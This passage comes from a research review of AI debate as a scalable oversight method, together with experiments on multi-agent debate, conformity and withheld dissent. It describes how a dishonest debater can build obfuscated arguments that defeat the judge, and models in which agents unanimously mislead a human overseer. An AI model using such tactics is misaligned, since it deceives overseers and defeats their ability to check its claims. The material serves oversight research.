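Now suppose all 100 steps are correct and Bob is the dishonest one. He can make the same objection in the same words, and the judge again finds nothing wrong with the remaining step. The two transcripts look alike in 99 cases out of 100.

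Checking more steps helps only slowly. A judge who starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and who then finds *k* different steps correct, should put the probability of a flaw at

$$\frac{100-k}{200-k}.$$

If the judge has found no error, the probability that the argument still contains one is 49.7% after checking one step, 47.4% after ten and 33.3% after fifty. It falls below 10% only after 89 steps, when the judge has checked almost the whole argument. The debate is at a stalemate, and the transcript doesn't show whether the cause is a hidden error or a baseless objection.

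The dispute still narrowed from 100 steps to one at the expected rate, but the chance that the disputed part contained the error fell just as fast, from 100% to about 1%. Narrowing a dispute is progress only when the objector knows enough to choose the part that contains the error.

Both debaters can know that an argument fails without knowing where. For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. To find the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks unlike an honest proof. They were more worried about their physics examples, where they saw no easy way to tell the honest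 and dishonest arguments apart.

They also gave a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. She then defends each assertion the same way. After seven repetitions there are 128 assertions, of which only one is false.

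Barnes and Christiano had already dealt with a cruder form of stalling, in which a dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. Under their halting rule, both debaters say after each round whether they would give up a little of their score to choose the next point of dispute, and the debate ends if neither would. This discourages loops, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. If Bob has a 1% chance of finding the error, he should give up no more than 1% of what winning is worth to him to continue. If the rule required more, the debate would end with the false argument still standing.

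### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for Bob to guess. Alice must write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, which is the only step the judge checks. With 100 steps, Bob does 100 checks and the judge does one. If Bob raises no objection, the overseer accepts Alice's answer.

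The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task requires, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. These results hold only if there is a complete argument that people could check and Alice can write it down. An expert model that reaches its answers through intuitions learned from data may have no such argument.

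The protocol can also handle human judgments that vary. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one for a methodological flaw. She estimates that three quarters of people would agree the flaw is there. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

This version works only if small errors in the judgments have a limited effect on the conclusion. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For 100 steps, *K* would have to be well below 10, but it is close to 100 when all the steps must hold. The theorem describes how the number of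 judgments grows, but its constants are impractical. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol would require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

### Asking the objector for probabilities

When the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters must select parts of it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed who selects them. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the error. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, in proportion to their size. The points at stake grow each round, so catching Bob's error in a late round makes up for earlier losses. After a fixed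 number of rounds, the judge compares Bob's last probability with human judgment.

In the flawed 100-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. If Alice doesn't know where the error is, any step she picks will be correct 99% of the time, as Bob said. She therefore gains nothing on average by betting against him, so an obfuscated argument no longer gives an advantage.

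But if all 100 steps are correct and Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice gains only one hundredth of a point by showing that a step is certain instead of 99% likely. She earns almost as little for the sound argument as for the flawed one. The protocol therefore rewards an honest prover properly only if the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. When all 100 steps must hold, changing one randomly chosen step changes each step with only 1% probability but always overturns the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 100. Splitting the argument in two at every round doesn't help, because each split has a $\rho$ of 2 and the factors multiply.

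Scientific evidence is often more stable. Suppose a claim counts as true if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is only 4.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover who can break the problem into stable subclaims, and answer them all, earns an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. It also shows that for any prover, some estimator using somewhat more computation than the prover can keep the average payoff to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the prover's accuracy, plus a small error. This upper bound doesn't require stability. Unstable arguments fail whether they are true or false, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims.

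For an overseer with one debate to judge, the guarantee has a serious gap, because it concerns average payoffs over many questions. A prover's score in a single debate doesn't settle who was right. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256 of a point, so even the average takes many debates to measure. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using the correct answers, so training would have to find it some other way. (The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

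### How many debates it takes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) closed part of this gap. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. If its $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a subclaim the judge can check.

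Bob doesn't need to know where the error is. If Alice's original claim is false, each run of the debate exposes her with a probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}.$$

This holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The table gives the number of independent debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim when there is one level of subclaims.

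| Alice's argument | $\rho$ | Chance per debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers agree, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| All 100 steps must hold | 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 |

For the bottom two rows, the judge would do better to check every subclaim. For the top row, the saving is large and grows with depth. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, the lowest level has 970,299 items, but 191 debates are enough if $\rho$ is 4 at each level.

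Li and colleagues also proved that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$ for any protocol that can consult human judgment only by asking questions. Better debate rules therefore can't make the 100-step argument feasible to judge under these conditions. An overseer should instead ask for a more robust argument or use a different kind of check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests, for example, that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol could handle uncertain empirical claims while a proof-checking program handles the mathematical ones.

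If an argument is robust enough, the overseer may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They designed single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays correct even if a small share of the answers are wrong, so the judge only needs to spot-check. For example, if the result can be wrong only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error whenever the result is wrong. But their method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas a debate can break a problem down as it goes.

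### When the debate never starts

All these protocols assume that an agent will object to a false claim. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses agents who can choose whether to disagree. Every agent knows the correct answer, but the human does not. The agents commit to answers one after another, each seeing the earlier commitments. If they all give the same answer, the human must accept it. Otherwise, the agents present evidence for their answers over a fixed number of rounds, and the human chooses.

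Suppose each agent mainly wants the human to choose its answer and to credit it rather than another agent that gave the same one, but also slightly prefers to mislead the human. Suppose too that evidence for the truth is slightly more persuasive than evidence for a falsehood. Sornwanee proved that, with two possible answers and enough rounds, an even number of agents will all commit to the true answer and an odd number will all commit to the false one. In a long debate, the answer with more supporters would win, and the truth would win a tie. Ties are possible only in an even-sized group, so the truth has an advantage there. In an odd-sized group, the preference for misleading the human decides the outcome.

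In either case the agents are unanimous and the debate never takes place. Its planned length still matters because the agents choose their answers by anticipating how a debate would end. The theorem requires enough rounds for the evidence to overcome the human's initial opinion. If the human starts 90% confident in one answer, and each piece of evidence for the truth is 10% stronger than evidence for the falsehood, the theorem requires at least 22 rounds.

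In this model, stopping at consensus can fail even though every agent knows the truth. If the agents slightly prefer to help the human but the truth is slightly harder to support, the pattern reverses, and odd-sized groups are truthful. The overseer would have to know which case applied, but couldn't tell from a unanimous answer. The model is very simple and assumes that agents reason perfectly about one another, so it is not a practical guide to how many agents to use.

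## Experiments that follow debates round by round

To test whether debate moves agents towards the truth or only towards one another, experimenters record every answer in every round.

*Who Convinced Whom?* followed debates round by round in three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of one model debated each of 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety for three rounds, and 600 of those questions for twelve rounds. Each debate had a reflection control of the same length, in which the agents worked alone. About 70% of the questions had a reference answer.

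### Twelve rounds of debate

When the opening answers differed, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, depending on the model, compared with about 36% under reflection. Most changes came early, and between 70% and 90% of debating groups never changed an answer after the first round. Between rounds 6 and 11, the agents wrote about eight million tokens, but the results changed by half a percentage point.

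Of the groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the opening majority's answer. With Qwen and Gemma, this share was almost the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. Llama groups, however, had overturned the opening majority in 36% of the cases where they ended up right and 20% of those where they ended up wrong.

Three rounds of debate made the majority answer only slightly more accurate than a vote on the opening answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% with Qwen and by 1.2 points with Gemma, while the 0.5-point gain with Llama was inconclusive. These figures cover only questions on which a program could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the opening round, so counting them as wrong would have inflated the gain to about three points. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier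 comparisons of debate with voting.

Wrong consensus was more common under debate than under reflection. It rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions with Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% with Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points with Gemma. Part of the increase occurs because groups that agree more often have more chances to agree on a wrong answer, and debate did not make the majority less accurate overall. But debate also removed disagreement that could have warned an overseer of an error. When the opening majority was wrong, debating agents ended up unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% and 43% for reflecting agents.

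### Three agents that count as one

To measure how independent the agents' errors remain after a debate, *Who Convinced Whom?* scores each agent as right or wrong on each question and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the agents' scores. The number of effective independent voters is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

The average score of three correlated agents varies by chance as much as the average score of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents. If the agents' errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3. It falls to 2 when $\rho$ is 0.25, and to 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together and $\rho$ is 1.

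On questions where the opening answers differed, debating groups had 1.5 to 1.9 effective voters after the first round and 1.02 to 1.07 after the twelfth, when reflecting groups still had 1.70 to 2.10. A value of 1.07 corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.9. In the urn example, three independent agents were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right 64.8% of the time. If all three instead share a single agent's answer in nine cases out of ten, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the majority is right only 60.5% of the time.

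A low number means that three matching answers at the end of a debate are little better evidence than one, so the overseer has good reason to keep the opening answers, which the agents gave before they could influence one another. A low number does not prove that the debate did harm, because agents that always converged on the truth would produce one too.

### Answers that change before the reasoning

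An agent that changes its answer usually explains why, and an overseer might use the explanation to judge whether an argument persuaded it. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested whether this works by replaying turns in which an agent had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question. In each replay, the agent had to choose an answer after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning.

| Model | New answer already chosen, debate | New answer already chosen, reflection |
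|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the changes during debate, the agent's written reasoning probably justified a choice it had already made. Two further tests with Qwen checked how robust this measurement is, with mixed results. Adding neutral filler before the forced choice made little difference, but adding the model's reasoning about an unrelated question shrank the gap between debate and reflection from 43 points to less than five, mostly because the reflection figure rose to 48%.

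Agents that committed early may still have responded to the arguments, since a language model can take in an argument while reading it. The other agents' reasoning moved Qwen's preference more than twice as much as their bare answers did. Labels also affected the agents, and identical text had considerably more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier answer instead of another agent's. All three models gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its professional status, and a "professor" with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

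An agent can write a sensible justification for a good change or a bad one, so the overseer can't tell them apart by reading the explanation. Checking whether the argument the agent cites is correct works better.

### Accuracy lost along the way

Small average gains can hide large losses in particular groups. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds on three benchmarks. Debate gave lower accuracy than a vote on the opening answers in 21 of the 30 cases. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on common-sense questions, but rose for six of them on grade-school mathematics. The largest loss was on the MMLU exam questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

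The agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and correct agents switched to wrong answers more often in the second round than in the first. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not reliably help, and in many cases made harmful switches more frequent. These models are old and weak by current standards, and many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. Still, the results show that adding weaker agents to a debate can lower its accuracy.

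*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among ten agents with a reflection control. With the small model Ministral-3-8B on difficult arithmetic word problems, accuracy under debate was 27.7% after round 1, 18.3% after round 2 and 20.7% after round 3. The model got 100 problems right under reflection but wrong under debate. In 96 of them, at least one debating agent had the right answer in round 1. In 56, a majority did, so a vote after round 1 would have got those problems right.

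### Problem drift

A debate can also get worse because the agents lose sight of the task. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, called this "problem drift". They measured it as the change in the score of the group's answer from one round to the next, so a negative value means the answer got worse. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert roles debated for seven rounds on ten tasks and voted at the end of each round.

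On all ten tasks, more debates ended below their first-round score than above it. The table gives five examples, and its last column shows the share of drifting debates that later returned to at least their earlier score.

| Task | Improved | Worsened | Recovered after drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% | 8.5% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 37.9% | 54.1% | 19.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% | 44.7% |
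| MMLU-Pro exam questions | 4.0% | 8.7% | 25.9% |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.5% |

The figures for translation and summaries probably overstate the damage. A program scored these texts by their similarity to a single reference text, so a harmless change of wording could count as a decline. On multiple-choice questions, a decline meant the group had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, the largest average loss came in the second round.

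Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked what had gone wrong from a list of problems, often choosing more than one. The most common was lack of progress, in 60 excerpts (35%), followed by low-quality feedback in 45 and lack of clarity in 43. Logical errors appeared in only 28. The experts found none of the listed problems in 29 excerpts.

One translation debate shows how a lack of progress can lead to a worse answer. The draft read "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", and the agent playing a translator saw no need to change it further. The agent playing a native English speaker called the draft good but proposed "To make such a claim would be presumptuous and condescending" instead, then conceded that the original was suitable for general use. The agents had run out of serious objections but still had instructions to improve the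 draft.

The 35% doesn't measure how often debates reach deadlock, because the category covered repetition and inefficiency as well as unproductive disagreement. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, so much of the repetition came after they had agreed. The experts read only drifting debates, so we can't tell from their labels whether repetition is less common in debates that go well. Becker and colleagues point out that repetition alone cannot lower the score, because the answer has to change first.

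DRIFTJudge, a language model that compares each round's answer with the previous one, was built to detect drift without an answer key. On MMLU-Pro, it caught 57% of drifting rounds and correctly passed 92% of the others, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 24 rounds in 1,000 drifted, of which the judge would catch 14 while raising 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 91%, lower than the roughly 98% that a judge would achieve by never raising an alarm.

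Correcting drift only partly worked. One remedy added a fourth agent that gave feedback on the discussion, and another deleted the drifting round and ran it again. When the remedies were triggered by checking against the correct answers instead of by a detector, feedback cut the number of drifting debates from 49 to about 40 out of 373, and rerunning cut it to about 36. Feedback had a larger effect with weaker agents, preventing 31% of drift. With DRIFTJudge as the trigger, rerunning reduced the accuracy lost over seven rounds from 4.65 to 2.59 points. For the weaker model Qwen2-7B, feedback reduced the loss from 3.66 to 0.08 points. Even with correction, stopping the average debate after the first round would have worked at least as well.

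### What tone reveals

How strongly agents say they disagree is one sign that an overseer can see in a live debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Two or three agents, built from newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, replied to one another under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. With each reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now preferred.

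Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the instructions rated their level of agreement the same way in 82% to 92% of cases, so the wording usually matched the reported agreement. But in two-agent debates, agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns, and in every set-up more than 90% of final choices were the same as the opening choice.

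One explanation is that many agents preferred the same option from the start and so had no reason to switch. Qian tested this by secretly instructing one agent to oppose whatever it had just read. The share of recipients reporting disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but they changed their option in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4% in the ordinary debates. An overseer who decided whether to prolong or end a debate by how heated or friendly it sounded would mostly be responding to the agents' prompts.

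Explicit concessions were more informative. Agents that reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back switched options in every case in two of the three set-ups and in 55% of cases in the third, although each figure rests on 20 cases or fewer. Those that kept disagreeing switched at most 3% of the time. A concession is therefore a good sign that an agent has changed its opinion, but survey questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinion is better.

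These agents were more stable than the Qwen agents in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which converged rapidly. Debate raised unanimity among the Qwen agents by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. Qian's agents were newer models and answered one message at a time, while the Qwen agents saw two others' answers at once. Either difference could explain the contrast. An overseer should measure how readily its own agents concede in general before drawing strong conclusions from whether they concede in a particular debate.

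### What answer changes reveal

Many agents change their answers without any debate, so a changed answer is weaker evidence that a debate is working than it seems. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On the 1,040 questions they analysed where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered alone. The rate ranged from 12% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% with Qwen3-Plus, so the same number of changes can mean very different things in different systems.

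Among the agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An overseer who saw such a switch would have had only a 36% chance of seeing a correction.

Agents were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one that another agent had given (33%) than from a correct answer to a wrong one (24%). These figures adjust for how many agents supported each side. But about half of the wrong agents that had kept their answer alone had no correct peer to learn from. Hao and colleagues tested the effect of support separately by choosing the answers that an agent saw from its four peers. The agent answered correctly 6% of the time when none of the peers was right, 14% when one was, 61% when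 two were and 89% when three were.

In the group's vote, the corrections and errors that debate introduced cancelled out. A vote on the opening answers was right on 76.2% of questions. One round of reflection raised this to 77.35%, and one round of debate with full reasoning reached the same figure while using 57% more tokens. Compared with reflection, debate corrected the majority on 107 questions and misled it on another 107. A count of changed answers would have missed this, and only the comparison with reflection shows that debate added nothing to the vote's accuracy.

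### What unanimity reveals

Unanimity and accuracy sometimes rise together. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 graduate-level science questions, and both measures rose mostly during the first four rounds, then levelled off. The experimenters therefore limited debates to four rounds. But the pilot was small, and both averages could rise even if the unanimous debates were not the ones that reached correct answers.

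Agents that agree on an answer may disagree about the reasons. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of three agents that all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says that it stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. The explanations are incompatible and only the second is right, but a count of the answers would show perfect agreement.

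In a test on about 1,000 medical questions, software compared the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer. After one round of debate, the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one benchmark and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The similarity of the agents' reasoning also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 and 0.769 on a scale where 1 means identical, though it should have risen if they had come to share an explanation. Accuracy did not change significantly.

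The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the comparison leaves out questions on which no two agents gave the same answer. On the first benchmark, these rose from 0.4% before debate to 15.2% after it. Under a worst-case assumption about the missing questions, contradictions would be higher after debate than among agents that never talked. The finding that debate fails to bring the agents' reasoning together holds even under this assumption.

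Wang and Yang then required each agent to tie every claim to a named medical fact and to state whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. Similarity rose to about 0.91, and some contradictions that vague wording would have hidden became visible. Accuracy was 2.4 to 6 points lower than in ordinary debate, though the differences were not statistically significant. Shared reasoning therefore does not guarantee a right answer either, but explicit claims give an overseer something to check.

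Disagreement among the opening answers may be the most useful sign that a debate's eventual consensus is more likely to be wrong. In the twelve-round Qwen debates in *Who Convinced Whom?*, 13.7% of all questions with a reference answer ended in wrong consensus, compared with 40% of those on which the opening answers had differed. The 40% estimate rests on only about 45 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 56%, but even the low end is about twice the overall rate. By round twelve nearly all the debates looked equally settled, so an overseer who had kept only the final answers could not have identified the riskier ones.

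## Experiments on dissent that is withheld, ignored or overruled

When copies of one model answer the same exam question, a dissenter has no facts that the others lack. In hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus used with human groups in 1985, the experimenter gives some facts to everyone and others to single members. The experimenter divides them so that the shared facts favour a wrong choice and only the pooled facts reveal the right one. The group succeeds only if members say what they know and the others take it into account.

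Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, had panels of five agents choose between two job candidates. The evidence consists of positive findings from reference checks, which all count equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings. Every agent reads the same briefing, which favours the weaker candidate. Each agent also has private notes, and an "informed" agent has more of them. With one informed agent on the panel, the counts are:

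| Evidence | Findings for the stronger candidate | Findings for the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 1 | 3 |
| Briefing and an ordinary agent's notes | 3 | 4 |
| Briefing and the informed agent's notes | 5 | 4 |
| Briefing and everyone's notes | 13 | 8 |

Four of the five agents therefore start out favoring the wrong candidate. Very little sharing would correct them, since two more findings for the stronger candidate change an ordinary agent's count from 3–4 to 5–4.

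Even recent models often fail at such tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these discussions were little or no better than voting at random.

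When a group of agents gets an answer wrong, one agent may have withheld the decisive fact, or it may have stated the fact and then deferred to the others. Group scores don't distinguish between these cases, so researchers need a record of what each agent answers in private.

### Four behaviours and a threshold

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model from four behaviours that earlier studies had repeatedly observed in language models.

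1. Withholding: an agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with probability $c$.
2. Internalisation: an agent that has withheld its answer adopts the majority's answer in private too, with probability $a$.
3. Reconsideration: an agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
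4. Correction: an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability $r$.

The last two combine into a net correction rate, $\gamma=\rho(2r-1)$, which is positive when reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than not.

Whether discussion can overturn a wrong majority depends on whether a small minority with the right answer grows. For example, 100 agents might be right in a very large group where almost everyone is wrong, with $a=0.5$, $\rho=1$ and $r=0.8$, so that $\gamma=0.6$.

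| | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold their answer and adopt the wrong one | −15 | −35 |
| State their answer, reconsider and switch to the wrong one | −14 | −6 |
| Wrong agents who see a right answer and correct themselves | +56 | +24 |
| Right agents afterwards | 127 | 83 |

In the left-hand column, 30 of the correct agents withhold their answer, and half of those adopt the wrong one. The other 70 speak up, find that every agent they can see disagrees, and reconsider, and a fifth of them switch to the wrong answer. Each of their 70 statements also prompts, on average, one wrong agent to reconsider, and 80% of those agents find the right answer. In the right-hand column, too few correct agents speak up to offset the number who switch to the wrong answer.

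In general, the minority changes by a factor of

$$\Lambda(c)=\underbrace{c(1-a)}_{\text{withhold, stay right}}+\underbrace{(1-c)\bigl(1-\rho(1-r)\bigr)}_{\text{speak, stay right}}+\underbrace{(1-c)\rho r}_{\text{others corrected}}=1-ca+(1-c)\gamma.$$

It grows when $(1-c)\gamma$ is larger than $ca$, which means when the withholding rate is below a critical value:

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

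In the example, $c^*$ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. (Because statements reach the other agents one round later, the steady growth at $c=0.3$ is nearer 18% per round than 27%, and the decline at $c=0.7$ nearer 13% than 17%. The threshold is the same.)

If agents never internalise what they say, $c^*$ is 1, because an agent that hides the right answer still has it and can state it later. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, $\gamma$ is zero or negative, and a small right minority can't take over even when everyone speaks openly. As in the urn model of Choi and colleagues, discussion improves accuracy only if something favours the truth. Above $c^*$, a group can end up right only if enough of its members start out right. For an overseer facing a wrong majority, more rounds would help below $c^*$ but would gradually remove the remaining dissent above it.

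### Nine models under three instructions

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked every agent for two answers in each round, using separate calls. One answer was public. In the prompt for the other, they told the agent that nobody on the panel would see it. An agent could disclose one of its private findings with its public answer, but it could not argue for its choice. They tested nine language models on 120 hiring tasks, with up to three informed agents per panel and three rounds of discussion.

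The agents worked under three conditions. In one, the prompt included a request for honest answers and the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Another had no such instruction. In the third, agents were told that the team valued agreement and that they should defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong.

Withholding was lowest under the honesty instruction and highest under the one that valued agreement. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion (the team's final accuracy minus that of a vote on the opening answers) shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to $c^*$. The ranking held when the experimenters measured withholding and gain on separate sets of tasks, so it did not result from measuring both in the same debates.

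Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent than the older GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, which don't. They were still above their threshold under every instruction, because their private answers tended to move to the majority along with their public ones. In the six models where the experimenters could switch reasoning off or turn it down, doing so increased the gain from discussion but did not consistently change withholding.

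Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini panels more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, and they gained more from discussion despite using that evidence less well and being built on a weaker model. An overseer who asks each agent only for its answer and its best supporting evidence may therefore never see the fact that matters. Asking each agent for the strongest evidence against its own answer is a simple remedy to try.

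In a further experiment, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then controlled withholding directly in four models. When their software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain almost vanished. That was nearly guaranteed, since a team scored on its public answers can hardly change its verdict if they all have to copy the majority. Replacing the public answers with the private ones was a better test. It raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed, and so the only one with much hidden dissent to reveal.

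The pattern recurred on two other benchmarks, HiddenBench and MedEInst. Agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one wrong option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld it most on MedEInst, where one crucial clue changes a medical diagnosis, but even that clue looks weak beside the shared case description.

The relationship was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The net correction rate was negative in every setting, so $c^*$ was zero and the model predicted that no team would recover from a wrong majority, but some teams did. Wrong answers on MuSiQue are free text and vary widely, so a right answer needs fewer supporters to lead, and a document stays visible once an agent has shared it.

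The model also underestimated such recoveries elsewhere. They happened when private clues reached the shared evidence, which the model leaves out. The threshold is therefore more useful for comparing ways of setting up a debate than for deciding when to stop one. In a live debate, an overseer would learn more from checking whether agents are still sharing new facts than from the threshold.

### What a private answer measures

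The withholding rate in these experiments counts every round in which an agent publicly states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the round before. It therefore includes rounds in which new evidence had changed the agent's private answer too, not just silent disagreement. In most of the rounds counted for the reasoning models, the private answer had moved to the majority's and the available evidence also supported it. Dissent withheld in the strict sense, where an agent's public and private answers differ in the same round, appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and under the instruction that valued agreement.

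A private answer may not be a belief. It is more text generated from a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues use it only as a measurement. The wording of the request also affects the results. When they asked for both answers in a single reply, rounds that had counted as internalisation counted as withholding instead, although the withholding rate was fairly stable. Weaker models changed their private answers even in rounds with no dissent and no new evidence.

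A difference between the two answers may therefore be noise, and an overseer should find out how often an agent's private answer changes when nothing else has. The checks also cost money, since they raise the number of calls from 20 to 35 for five agents and three rounds of discussion. Running them on a sample of debates, or once before accepting a consensus, may be enough. Estimating $c^*$ also requires questions with known answers, because the net correction rate can't be measured without them.

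### Right answers that the team discards

A dissenter who speaks up can still lose the vote. *The Cost of Consensus* measured how often at least one of ten debating agents had the right answer and how often the team's vote chose it. The last column shows how often agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round.

| Benchmark and model | Some agent right | Team right | Adopted the most common answer |
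|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 39.3% | 58.4% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 60.7% | 85.5% |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 62.0% | 80.5% |
| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 45.0% | 70.2% |

The gaps on science and logic partly reflect luck. Those questions have four options, so at least one of ten agents guessing independently would be right 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely in arithmetic, so Ministral's 32-point gap there is better evidence of lost knowledge.

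The paper identifies conformity as the strongest predictor of the gap, but the agents that conformed least had the largest gap. On arithmetic, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. They usually didn't adopt the majority's answer, and the agents agreed less than they did under reflection (42% versus 55%).

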